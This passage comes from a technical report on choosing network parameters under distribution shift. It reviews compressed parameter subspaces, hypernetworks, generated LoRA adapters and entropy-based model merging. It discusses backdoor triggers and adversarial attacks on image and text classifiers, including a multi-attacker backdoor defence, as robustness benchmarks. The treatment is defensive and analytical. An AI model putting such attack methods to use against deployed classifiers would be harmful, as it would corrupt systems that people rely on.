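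The second theorem fails in this example because the gradients of the two original losses at the solution are −4/3 and +4/3, which point in opposite directions. With squared distances, the pulls between each pair of networks are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero over all the networks. Each network's own gradient balances the pull on it, so those gradients must also sum to zero. The proof gets the opposite result because it starts from (a − b)² ≥ 0, where a and b are the gradients, and then treats the inequality as an equality, which amounts to assuming that a and b are the same.

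The proof of the third theorem relies on the second. Its conclusion holds in the example, but it concerns the wrong quantity for selecting parameters. If the best weight for a new dataset is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, a random point between the uncompressed end-points is on average 0.67 away from it, and a random point between the compressed ones is 0.52 away. But the uncompressed range always contains the best weight, while the compressed range contains it only a third of the time. Compression therefore helps when a point is picked at random but hurts when the range can be searched. The penalty does not affect the centre, which is 0 for every β.

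Real networks differ from this example because their loss is not a simple bowl, and the straight line between two of them can cross a region of high loss. A shorter line is less likely to do so. The penalty may therefore still help by keeping the networks in one basin, where mixtures work, though it makes each network less specialised. Only experiments can show which effect is larger. Datta and Shadbolt also concede in a corollary that the best parameters for a blend of datasets need not be the same blend of the end-points.

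### Accuracy on perturbed images

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and a very small network with three convolutional layers of 16 channels each. Stopping at a training loss of 1.0 leaves its test accuracy at 55–65%, far below the 95% of the clean-image specialist in the previous section. Every network comes from a single training run.

The strongest baseline is CutMix, a data augmentation method that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the unweighted mean of the other six.

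| | Clean | Backdoor | Adversarial | Permutation | Stylization | Rotation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 55.6 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 55.1 | 37.2 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| Training on simulated backdoors | 52.3 | 45.0 | 31.2 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 55.4 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
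| Backdoor-trained subspace, centre | 55.3 | 55.3 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 44.2 |
| Backdoor-trained subspace, ensemble | 55.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Backdoor-trained subspace, best interpolated point | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 49.1 |
| Stylization-trained subspace, centre | 57.5 | 21.2 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 38.3 |
| Rotation-trained subspace, centre | 19.0 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 19.3 |
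| Rotation-trained subspace, best interpolated point | 59.6 | 38.2 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 23.7 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

In the abstract of the workshop version, Datta and Shadbolt claim that a compressed subspace can maximise average accuracy over a broad range of shifts. In the full paper, they acknowledge that the subspace does worse than data augmentation on stylized and rotated images, but maintain that it does better on average. Their table doesn't support this: over all six columns, the centre of the backdoor-trained subspace averages 44.2%, against 49.2% for data augmentation. Without the clean images, the averages are 42.0% and 47.9%. The subspace is ahead over the first four columns, with 53.3% against 48.7%. Even the best interpolated point, chosen with the test labels, only matches data augmentation.

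The centre's deficits are also better established than its gains. It leads by 5.1 points on permutations, but accuracy there varies by more than 20 points from one random pattern to another. With 100 patterns, the lead has a standard error of about 3 points if the two sets of scores are independent. The centre trails by 25 points on stylized images and 23 points on rotated images.

Training a subspace on a perturbation did not make its centre better on new examples of that perturbation. On images in new styles, the centre of the stylization-trained subspace gets 24.2%, and the centre of the backdoor-trained subspace, which was trained without stylized images, gets 23.9%. On rotated images, the centre of the rotation-trained subspace gets 27.4%, and the centre of the backdoor-trained subspace gets 28.2%.

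Some of the backdoor scores may not measure the trigger's effect. The centre of the backdoor-trained subspace has a mean accuracy of 55.3% on both clean and backdoored images, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points over three test sets in both cases. The best interpolated point also has identical entries in the two columns. According to the caption, Datta and Shadbolt evaluated the backdoor attack "w.r.t. clean samples", so both columns may contain the same measurement.

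The adversarial attack seems to have been weak. Weng, Lee and Wu used PGD to reduce an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy, but here the network trained with CutMix, which is not a defence against such attacks, still gets 40.4% under a nominally much larger perturbation. The best interpolated point is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An attack computed against the network being tested should not raise its accuracy, so the attack was probably computed for some other point in the subspace.

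The baseline result is also somewhat suspect, because a small convolutional network trained on upright images loses surprisingly little, only about four points, when the images are rotated to arbitrary angles. If its true score on rotated images is much lower, the subspace compares more favorably.

An appendix shows that the results also vary erratically with the number of training sets and the depth of the network. With 2, 3, 5 and 10 backdoored sets, the centre scores 29.6%, 55.3%, 49.9% and 49.9% in a three-layer network, and 60.2%, 48.4%, 50.7% and 52.7% in a six-layer one. Going from two sets to three raises accuracy by 26 points in the three-layer network but lowers it by 12 in the six-layer one. For stylization, with the same numbers of sets, the three-layer centre scores 13.6%, 57.5%, 39.3% and 34.4%. The main results use three layers and three sets, the best three-layer design for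 both perturbations. Each design was run only once, so it's impossible to tell how much of this variation is chance.

None of these tests involves a joint shift, even by Datta and Shadbolt's own definition, because the perturbations come one at a time.

### A good parameter set that averaging misses

The rotation-trained subspace has the widest gap between usable and oracle results in the table. On clean images, its centre gets 19.0% accuracy, not far above the 10% of random guessing, and the ensemble of 1,000 points gets 19.2%. One point in the subspace gets 59.6%, more than any of the baselines.

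The training angles explain much of this. The three networks trained on images rotated by 90°, 0° and 270° respectively, so the second trained on upright images. The search can return that network unchanged by giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Finding it requires only the knowledge that the test images are upright, not interpolation between the networks.

Averaging probably fails because the networks need different filters. A filter that detects horizontal edges in upright images has to detect vertical edges when the images are rotated by 90°, and the average of the two filters detects neither kind of edge well. The ensemble doesn't help, because nearly all of its random mixtures have the same problem.

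On images rotated to 100 new angles, the best interpolated point averages 48.5%, compared with 27.4% for the centre. The search can choose a different point for each angle, so a method that estimates the angle from the images might close part of this 21-point gap, though rotating the images back would be simpler.

### Blends of several tasks

A second experiment isolates the effect of the penalty. Datta and Shadbolt took three five-class tasks from CIFAR-100 with the same coarse labels, such as aquatic mammals and flowers, and trained one network on each. They built new tasks by adding the images pixel by pixel, so that one image might combine a beaver, a dolphin and an otter and keep the label "aquatic mammals". Each task's weight in the sum took five values from 0 to 1, which gives 5³ = 125 blends, or 124 without the all-black one, which they left out. (The caption of their results gives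 the number of tasks as 50³, but in the more detailed appendix this is the number of candidate parameter sets.) Blends of three tasks meet the paper's definition of joint shift, although few deployed systems are likely to receive such images.

The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gets 20%.

| | Without the penalty (β = 0) | With the penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 28.5 | 33.4 |
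| Ensemble | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Best end-point (oracle) | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| Best interpolated point (oracle) | 38.2 | 53.4 |

The search for the best interpolated point excludes the end-points here, so the last row includes only true mixtures. The best mixture is nine points worse than the best end-point without the penalty and four points better with it, as we would expect if the penalty removed a region of high loss between the networks.

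The usable gain is much smaller. The penalty raises the best mixture by 15.2 points but the centre by only 4.9, which leaves the centre 20 points below the best mixture. Part of the best mixture's four-point lead over the best end-point may also be luck, since the mixture was the best of 125,000 candidates and the end-point the best of three.

The 38.2% is hard to reconcile with the search that the appendix describes. If each weight takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, neighbouring values differ by about 0.02, so the candidates include each end-point with all its parameters multiplied by 0.98. Such a small change should hardly affect the predictions, so the best candidate should come close to the best end-point's 47.2%, with or without the penalty. Perhaps the actual search was coarser. The 15-point advantage also comes from a single training run for each value of β, on the kind of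 data where the penalty did not visibly bring the networks closer together.

### Tasks that no network trained on

In the appendix, Datta and Shadbolt test subspaces on tasks absent from training. Two of these tasks keep the coarse labels used in training but have new fine labels, such as seals and whales. Five others share no labels with the training tasks.

For each group, they report the results of the single parameter set that does best over all the group's tasks, and the results of choosing the best set for each task separately. The difference between the two corresponds to the difference between L_one and L_many in the previous section, restricted to points in the subspace. These results are percentages for a six-layer network with the penalty.

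| Tasks | Centre | Best single set for all tasks (oracle) | Best set for each task (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training tasks | 33.9 | 43.3 | 59.4 |
| Two new tasks, familiar coarse labels | 34.8 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| Five new tasks, unfamiliar coarse labels | 18.4 | 28.0 | 30.9 |

On new tasks with familiar labels, the centre is as accurate as it is on the training tasks, and well above chance. Averaging the weights seems to discard most of what each network learned about the animals and flowers in its own task, and to keep what the tasks have in common.

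Choosing a separate parameter set for each task gains 16 points on the training tasks, but only about one point on the new tasks with familiar labels. Only the training tasks have end-points specialised for them. A wider network trained on two of the three tasks shows a similar but smaller difference, with gains of 17 and 5 points. Choosing parameters from the subspace therefore helps much more with the shifts it was trained for than with new ones, which are the shifts that test-time selection is supposed to handle.

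The results for unfamiliar labels are even weaker evidence. The centre of the subspace gets 18.4% accuracy, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, and only oracle selection exceeds chance. Datta and Shadbolt nevertheless describe the accuracy on these tasks as above chance, and suggest that the subspace contains enough random parameter sets to fit arbitrary tasks.

Luck could easily produce that excess on small test sets, and these seem to have been very small. Of the 40 reported scores for the centre and the best interpolated point on the training tasks, 39 are whole multiples of 1/180 to the precision given, which suggests 60 test images for each of the three tasks. If the new tasks also had 60 images each, a classifier guessing among five classes would get 20% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 30 independent guessers would get about 31%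 on average. The search had 125,000 candidates, and although many were nearly identical, together they were plausibly equivalent to at least 30 independent ones.

The centre's scores show how noisy these tests are. The centre is one fixed network, so its accuracy should be the same whether the search covers one task at a time or all of them, but the appendix reports 33.9% on the training tasks in one case and 27.2% in the other.

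Datta and Shadbolt also perturbed the images in these tests, which are the paper's closest approach to a realistic joint shift. On the new tasks with familiar labels, the centre's accuracy is 34.8% on unperturbed images, 33.3% under adversarial attack, 34.8% with random pixel patterns, 33.1% with stylization and 33.5% with rotation. These drops are at most 1.7 points, but they may not mean that the perturbations do little harm on top of a task shift, because rotation and stylization cut accuracy by about half in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A network that gets only a third of the images right may rely on crude cues such as overall colour, which rotation leaves intact, so its accuracy would fall little. The test also used so few images that it could miss a real loss of several points.

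Further experiments vary the network's width and the similarity of the tasks. A much wider six-layer network raised the centre's accuracy from 17.5% to 37.9% for two tasks with the same coarse labels, but brought no similar gain for two tasks with different coarse labels (23.5% and 21.7%). Extra capacity thus seems to help averaging only if the tasks have something in common.

The paper's widest gap between the centre of a subspace and the best point for each task occurs with three tasks that have entirely different labels. The centre of a three-layer subspace gets 19.0% on them, and the best points get 91.4%. Each task has its own specialist among the end-points, so the high figure may reflect three separate networks rather than a benefit of the subspace. The oracle figures in these experiments also differ from those elsewhere in the appendix. For the same three training tasks and network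 depth, one table gives 88.5% and another 59.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Related experiments and larger networks

A companion paper, *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), tests some of the design choices in a setting where a developer collects training data from several attackers, each with a different trigger. For each attacker, Datta and Shadbolt train a network on the data of all the other attackers, with a smaller penalty (β = 0.05). The goal is to recognise the true class of images that contain a trigger.

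With ten attackers, the resulting subspace classified 62.9% of such images correctly. Accuracy fell to 14.9% when the networks started from different random weights, and to 14.7% when training rewarded distance instead of penalising it. It fell to 44.0% when the networks trained one after another, and to 45.8% when each trained only on its own attacker's data.

The importance of a common start fits the evidence on linear mode connectivity. The last result is less favourable to the original method, in which each network trains only on its own data. Networks trained on overlapping data have much more in common, and this may matter as much as the penalty. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they reverse the penalty but never remove it.

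Datta and Shadbolt also tried this version on ResNet-50, a far larger network than the others, and report that it kept a good balance between recognising the true class and ignoring the trigger. This experiment comes closest to testing the method at scale, but it covers only one kind of attack and uses a modified training procedure.

In their next paper, *Multiple Modes for Continual Learning*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) use larger networks and datasets and a different method. They train several networks on a first task while pushing their weights apart. For each later task, they adjust the networks as little as possible and average their predictions rather than their weights. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, drawings and other kinds of image, two ResNet-18 networks trained on one domain after another averaged 57.5%. A single ResNet-50 with a standard safeguard against forgetting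 got 40.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained on all the domains together got 70.4%. These results support keeping several different networks, but they are not evidence for compressing them into a small region.

No independent replication of compressed parameter subspaces, or test of the original algorithm on a large network, seems to have appeared since 2022. The most informative next experiment would be to train a standard pretrained network several times with and without the penalty, using one set of labelled images to choose the point in the subspace and another to score it. This would take fairly little compute.

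## Networks that generate parameters from the test input

The best points in a compressed parameter subspace are hard to find without test labels. Instead of searching for one, a developer can train a second network that reads some information about the test data and outputs suitable parameters. This second network is a hypernetwork, and it works in two steps:

θ_I = h(φ; I)

ŷ = f(θ_I; x)

The hypernetwork h, with parameters φ, takes a conditioning input I and produces the parameters θ_I of the target network f, which classifies x. During training, the gradient of f's loss usually flows back through θ_I into φ. After training, φ stays fixed, so generating new parameters for f takes one pass through h and requires no labels.

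### What the hypernetwork receives

The easiest conditioning input is a task code, a short vector that identifies the task. Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, learned one code e_t for each task in a sequence. To keep the hypernetwork from forgetting earlier tasks while it learned task T, they minimised

ℓ_T + (λ/(T − 1)) Σ_{t<T} ‖h(φ*; e_t) − h(φ; e_t)‖²

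where ℓ_T is the loss on the new task and φ* is the hypernetwork as it was before. The second term keeps the generated parameters for old tasks where they were. It uses the old codes but no old images. On CIFAR-10 followed by groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, the generated networks forgot almost nothing.

Those results assume that someone supplies the right code at test time. When nobody did, von Oswald and colleagues generated a network for every code, ran the input through each, and kept the most confident prediction. On handwritten digits split into five pairs, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 69.5%. The right network separates its two digits almost perfectly, so nearly all the errors must come from choosing the wrong network. When each task instead shuffled the pixels in its own way, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 91.8%, presumably because the tasks look so different from one another.

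The conditioning input can also be a support set (a small sample from the new distribution) or a text description of the task. A sample can show that class proportions have changed, and a description can even show that the correct labels have changed.

The hardest case is I = x, where the hypernetwork must infer the shift from the single test input it is supposed to help classify. Generating parameters may make a good classifier easier to learn, but Tramèr and Boneh's bound for conflicting attacks still applies.

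### Learn2Weight

Datta designed Learn2Weight as a defence against altered reviews from a similar product category. The defender doesn't know which category the attacker will use, so the method creates substitutes from the defender's own data:

1. Train the target network on the defender's reviews, which gives parameters θ₀.
2. Alter these reviews with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Repeat this to make ten synthetic domains, and accept one only if it raises the target network's error rate by at most ten points.
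3. Train a network on each synthetic domain j, using the original labels, and record the weight difference Δθⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀.
4. Train a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one sequence and outputs another, to predict the weight difference from a single review.
5. At test time, predict Δθ for the new review and classify it with θ₀ + Δθ.

The predictor learns from only eleven domains, counting the unaltered one (j = 0, with a difference of about zero). If its training loss is the squared error, its best output for a review x is the average difference, weighted by the probability P(j|x) that x came from domain j. The adapted parameters are then

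θ₀ + Σⱼ P(j|x) Δθⱼ = Σⱼ P(j|x) θⱼ

This is a model soup whose weights depend on the input, so the networks should have to share a loss basin.

The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked reviews, averaged over three attack domains for each target network. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's predicted probabilities instead of the labels.

| Defence | Network for magazine reviews | Network for baby-product reviews |
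|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Defensive distillation | 56.9 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial training | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial training on the synthetic domains | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Learn2Weight | 82.7 | 75.4 |

The averages are more reliable than the individual figures, because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which attack domain produced which result. For the magazine network, one table lists 34.3% for baby products and 38.1% for books, and the other lists the reverse.

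The fourth row is the most informative comparison because that defence trains a single parameter set on the same synthetic data as Learn2Weight. Learn2Weight is ahead by 20 points on magazines and 15 on baby products. Part of this lead may come from Learn2Weight's size, since it adds a sequence model to the target network.

Learn2Weight also does better on attacked reviews than the undefended networks do on unaltered reviews from the same categories, where they average 69.2% and 64.7%. A defence that only cancelled the attack would probably not exceed those figures. Learn2Weight may also be correcting for the change of category, or the attacked reviews may be easier because of how the attacker selected them.

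The defence still raised accuracy when Datta changed the attacker's network. Across attacks computed on five architectures, from logistic regression to the language model BERT, accuracy was 31.5% to 49.3% without the defence and 67.8% to 85.5% with it. If the algorithm ran as printed, the attacks were also much stronger than the synthetic domains. An attack within the defender's own domain raised the error rate by 39 percentage points for magazines and 26 for baby products, compared with a limit of ten for a synthetic domain.

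These tests combine two shifts, an attack and a change of domain, but the tables omit accuracy on unaltered reviews after the defence. They therefore cannot support Datta's claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A hypernetwork with the compression penalty

Datta and Shadbolt added their distance penalty to a hypernetwork that receives the test image instead of a task code. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes. Without task codes, the term that protects old tasks has to compare predictions on old images, so the developer must keep those images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

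| | CIFAR-10 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 67.7 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| No penalty, right after learning each task | 63.7 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
| No penalty, after all tasks | 61.8 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 60.2 |
| Penalty, right after learning each task | 65.6 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
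| Penalty, after all tasks | 63.6 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

The penalty raises mean final accuracy from 60.2% to 62.6%, with a gain on every task. It also increases forgetting, contrary to Datta and Shadbolt's claim, if forgetting is measured as accuracy right after learning a task minus final accuracy. By that measure, forgetting averages 3.5 points with the penalty and 2.1 without. The penalised hypernetwork's final accuracy is still higher because it learned each task better initially.

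Even this measure of forgetting is doubtful. Group 5 is the last task, so no later training could cause the hypernetwork to forget it, and the two rows for each method should agree on it. They differ by 2.5 points without the penalty and by 3.2 with it. These gaps are about as large as the average losses on the other five tasks, so whatever caused them may account for most of the apparent forgetting.

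The experiment is also only indirect evidence for compressed subspaces. According to the printed loss, the penalty keeps the hypernetwork's own parameters φ close to copies saved after earlier tasks. It does not directly pull the generated parameter sets towards one another. The experiment covers only task shift, and all of its tasks were used in training.

### Reviews in a new language about a new product

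Volk, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *Example-based Hypernetworks for Multi-source Adaptation to Unseen Domains*, tested a change of language and product category together, using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and music in four languages. To test on English book reviews, for instance, they trained only on German, French and Japanese reviews of DVDs and music. They repeated this for all twelve pairs of language and product category. The language model had seen several languages in pretraining, so the test language was missing only from the labelled training data.

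One method first generates a "signature" for each example, consisting of the name of a training domain and some typical words. For a sentence pair about rural mail delivery, taken from an unseen collection of government texts, the signature was "travel: city, area, town, reports, modern". A hypernetwork turns the signature into the weights of the final classifier. The full version, Hyper-PADA, also adds the signature to the language model's input text. A simpler version gives the hypernetwork only a domain name, which is "unknown" for every test example.

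The table also includes a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, on an unseen type of text. Its scores are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

| | New language and product, accuracy (%) | New type of text, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| Best method without a hypernetwork | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| Hypernetwork given "unknown" | 83.7 | 77.4 |
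| Hypernetwork given the signature | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Hyper-PADA | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Training data includes the target domain | 86.3 | 81.8 |

The third row shows that most of the gain does not come from choosing parameters at test time. A hypernetwork that always receives "unknown" generates the same classifier every time, yet it accounts for 8.7 of the 9.5 points that Hyper-PADA gains on reviews. Generating a different classifier for each example adds 0.2 points on reviews and nothing on the second task. Training through a hypernetwork seems to help even when its output is constant at test time, perhaps because it encourages learning what the domains have in common.

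Volk and colleagues found that Hyper-PADA's advantage over a similar method without a hypernetwork tended to be larger where the generated weights varied more, but the rank correlation over the twelve targets was 0.475, below the roughly 0.59 needed for significance at the 5% level. They also tested a version of GPT-3, a much larger general model, with a few examples in its prompt. It outperformed Hyper-PADA on the reviews, which have this combined shift, reaching 90.1%, although it may have seen the test data in training.

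### Scans from a new hospital

*HyDA* (Serebro and Riklin-Raviv, 2025) generates weights from features of a medical image. A domain classifier learns to tell which dataset an image comes from, and a hypernetwork converts the classifier's internal features into the weights of some of the main network's last layers. The method assumes that features from an unseen hospital are approximately weighted sums of features from familiar hospitals, so it explicitly relies on interpolation.

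Serebro and Riklin-Raviv trained HyDA on two of three public collections of chest X-rays and tested it on the third. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. Averaged over five findings, HyDA raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on the NIH collection, from 0.80 to 0.82 on CheXpert and from 0.80 to 0.85 on VinDr. They observe that the gain was smallest on NIH, whose features separated poorly when it was absent from training. However, there are only three collections, and the gains on NIH and CheXpert differ by less than 0.005.

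The collections may also differ in how common each disease is, but AUC does not depend on class proportions. The experiment therefore measures the response to domain shift but would not detect most errors caused by a simultaneous label shift.

In a second test, HyDA estimated people's ages from brain scans. On unseen datasets, the average error fell by about two months, from 3.73 to 3.57 years, but it rose on two of the ten datasets. Another experiment suggests that a hypernetwork should generate only part of the target network. With two held-out datasets, the error was 4.16 years when the hypernetwork generated no layers, 3.79 with the best single layer and 4.17 with all three candidate layers.

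### Adapters for language models

Generating all the weights of a large language model would require an enormous output. Recent systems instead generate a LoRA adapter, a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The original model stays unchanged.

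*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already generated small modules, called adapters, from descriptions of tasks. It first trained a text model on many tasks whose inputs were preceded by descriptions, then trained a hypernetwork to produce an adapter from each description. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues applied the approach to large language models. Their hypernetwork's adapters matched the performance of nine existing ones on the corresponding tests, and it also produced useful adapters for tasks it had not seen. These methods address task shift, using the description to identify the new task.

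Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, generate an adapter from a handful of unlabelled prompts, without a task description. This is close to choosing parameters from a small sample of test data. On unseen benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, coding and multimodal tasks, they report average gains of up to 30% over the strongest adapters used in training. But those adapters were made for other tasks, so they are a fairly weak baseline. A comparison with a single adapter trained on all the tasks together would better test whether separate parameters are worthwhile.

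Other systems generate an adapter from a document. In Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues' *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the original model answers a question x with the document c in front of it, and the hypernetwork learns an adapter that gives similar answers without the document. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL( p_θ(y|x, c) ‖ p_{θ+h(φ; c)}(y|x) )

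In this report's terms, a new document is closest to concept shift, because the document supplies the answer and can change which answer to the same question is correct. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the original model's score with the text in its context.

By late 2026, document adapters also worked for much larger models. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generates them for a model with 284 billion parameters. On unseen documents, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, compared with 63.4% for the original model without the document. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback, and cites further work on code repositories and agent skills. *MoEGen* (2026) addresses the harder setting in which the adapter depends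 on each input. It chooses among compact codes and generates the adapter from them, so it doesn't need to store a full adapter for every speciality.

| System | Conditioning input | Shift tested | Several shifts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Weight | Test review | Attack and new product category | Yes |
| Hypernetwork with the CPS penalty | Test image | Familiar tasks learned in sequence | No |
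| Hyper-PADA | Signature of the test text | New language, product or type of text | Yes, language and product |
| HyDA | Domain features of the test scan | New source of scans | Not deliberately |
| Text-to-LoRA | Task description | New task | No |
| Drag-and-Drop LLMs | Unlabelled prompts | New task, sometimes from another domain | Partly |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Document | New or longer document | Partly |
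| Internalizer | Document | New document | No |

### Can a generator go beyond the shifts it was trained on?

The main objection to generated parameters is that the generator has to learn from examples of shifts. Given a new kind of shift, it may produce parameters for the most similar shift in its training data, or parameters that suit neither shift.

*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence of such a limit in a related class of methods. Four generative models that had learned from collections of trained networks mostly reproduced or averaged those networks. For one method, any two training networks were more than 50 units apart in weight space, but 94.4% of the generated networks were within 10 units of a training network. Another method seemed to improve on its training networks, but averaging 16 of those networks gave similar accuracy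 and errors. Larger or smaller models, different training lengths and stronger regularisation did not solve the problem.

Most of the hypernetworks above learn from the target network's errors on a task, and Zeng and colleagues distinguish such methods from the ones they tested. Their criticism applies more directly to generators that learn to reproduce trained weights, such as Learn2Weight. With squared error, Learn2Weight's best output would be an average of its eleven training networks. Drag-and-Drop LLMs also learns from pairs of prompts and trained weights, so its reported gains on unseen benchmarks are evidence that this kind of training does not always lead to mere copying.

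Text-to-LoRA can be trained either to reconstruct adapters or on the tasks themselves. According to the conference slides of Charakorn and colleagues, the version trained on reconstruction recovered the adapters' performance on familiar benchmarks, while the version trained on tasks performed better on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew. This suggests that a generator can generalize to unseen tasks but needs many training tasks to do so. Three perturbed datasets, as in the CPS experiments, or ten synthetic domains may be far too few.

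One experiment tested how far Doc-to-LoRA generalises to longer texts by having it store a four-digit number hidden in a text. It was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, divided into up to eight chunks, and generated an adapter for each chunk before joining the adapters. Recall stayed close to perfect up to about 40 chunks of 1,024 tokens each, then gradually declined. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes a transfer further from the training data, in which the generator passed information from a vision-language model to a text-only model, which could then classify images. This result is hard to explain as interpolation between training documents, although the vision-language model had already converted the images into a form the generator could use.

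Combined shifts are a separate difficulty because a generator may handle each of two shifts well on its own but never have been trained on both together. Hyper-PADA's results are encouraging here, but a fixed classifier achieved most of the same gain. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) aims to handle new combinations of familiar elements by generating adapters from instructions.

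*Latent Merger* (2026) addresses a similar problem with documents. Both generators it studies convert a document into an intermediate code, then convert the code into an adapter. Merging the codes of several documents and generating one adapter from the result worked better than merging the finished adapters. If the same holds for shifts, a developer who expects rotation and stylization together might do better to combine the codes for the two shifts than to average the two networks' weights, as a soup or the centre of a compressed subspace does.

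## Setting the mixing weights without labels

Suppose a developer has K networks, each fine-tuned on different data from the same pretrained parameters θ₀. Researchers call the difference τₖ = θₖ − θ₀ a task vector. Every choice of mixing weights λₖ gives one candidate parameter set:

θ(λ) = θ₀ + Σₖ λₖ τₖ

If the mixing weights sum to 1, the result is a soup of the K networks, and if they are all 0, it is the pretrained network. Croce and colleagues chose such weights by accuracy on a small labelled sample. Without labels, a system needs to choose them using a quantity it can compute from the inputs and the networks alone.

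No quantity computed without labels is a reliable guide to the mixing weights in every case, as the example of the hospital that could not tell an epidemic from a change in referrals shows. According to *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), the vast majority of test-time adaptation methods minimise the entropy of the predictions. This in effect assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct.

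### Four signals and their failures

The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c. It is 0 if the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest if all classes are equally likely.

| Signal | How a method uses it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction entropy | Favours networks or mixtures with confident predictions | A network is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between networks | Treats different predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar input | All the networks make the same error; also, disagreement does not show which network is right |
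| Distance to known domains | Favours the network whose training data look most like the input | The correct labels have changed but the images have not, or the images look different in a harmless way |
| Estimated uncertainty | Trains a separate output to measure how much evidence supports a prediction | That output is itself wrong on unfamiliar inputs |

Weighting networks by the inverse of their entropy can favor the worse network when its errors are confident. Suppose one network always gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of 0.99 but is right only half the time, while another gives 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Their entropies are 0.056 and 0.500, so the first network would get 90% of the weight.

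Estimated uncertainty can distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence for several classes, even when the entropy is the same. In evidential learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each of C classes. The probability of class c is (e_c + 1)/S and the uncertainty is C/S, where S = C + Σ e_c. With two classes, evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (50, 50) both give probabilities of one half, so the entropy is the same, but the uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

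### AdaMerging: lowering entropy by gradient descent

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, merged eight CLIP networks, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as recognising digits, traffic signs or satellite images. They adjusted the mixing weights λ by gradient descent to lower the average entropy of the merged network's predictions on unlabelled test images from all eight tasks. The task-wise version has one weight per network. The layer-wise version has one for each layer of each network, so it can take early layers mainly from one network and late layers mainly from another.

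AdaMerging justified its method by a rank correlation of 0.87 between entropy and loss on the test images. On a small vision transformer, the method reached 80.1% accuracy. Task arithmetic, which gives all the networks the same fixed weight, reached 69.1% with the best such weight, and joint training on all the labelled data reached 88.9%. However, the correlation was measured on familiar tasks, and a strong correlation across images does not guarantee that lowering entropy further will lower the loss.

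### T³: turning disagreement into a weight

Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T³*, mix two networks without gradient descent. One is a general CLIP network with parameters θ_g, and the other is an expert θ_e, fine-tuned from it on one type of medical image. Let p_g and p_e be their predictions for an input and m the average of the two. The method computes

JS = ½ KL(p_g ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_e ‖ m)

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−JS))

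θ = (1 − λ) θ_g + λ θ_e

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two networks put all their probability on different classes. The expert's weight therefore ranges only from 0.50 to 0.67. A further step adjusts λ when either network is extremely confident. If the expert's entropy is below 0.05, λ rises by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, if the general network's entropy is below 0.05, λ falls by 0.5.

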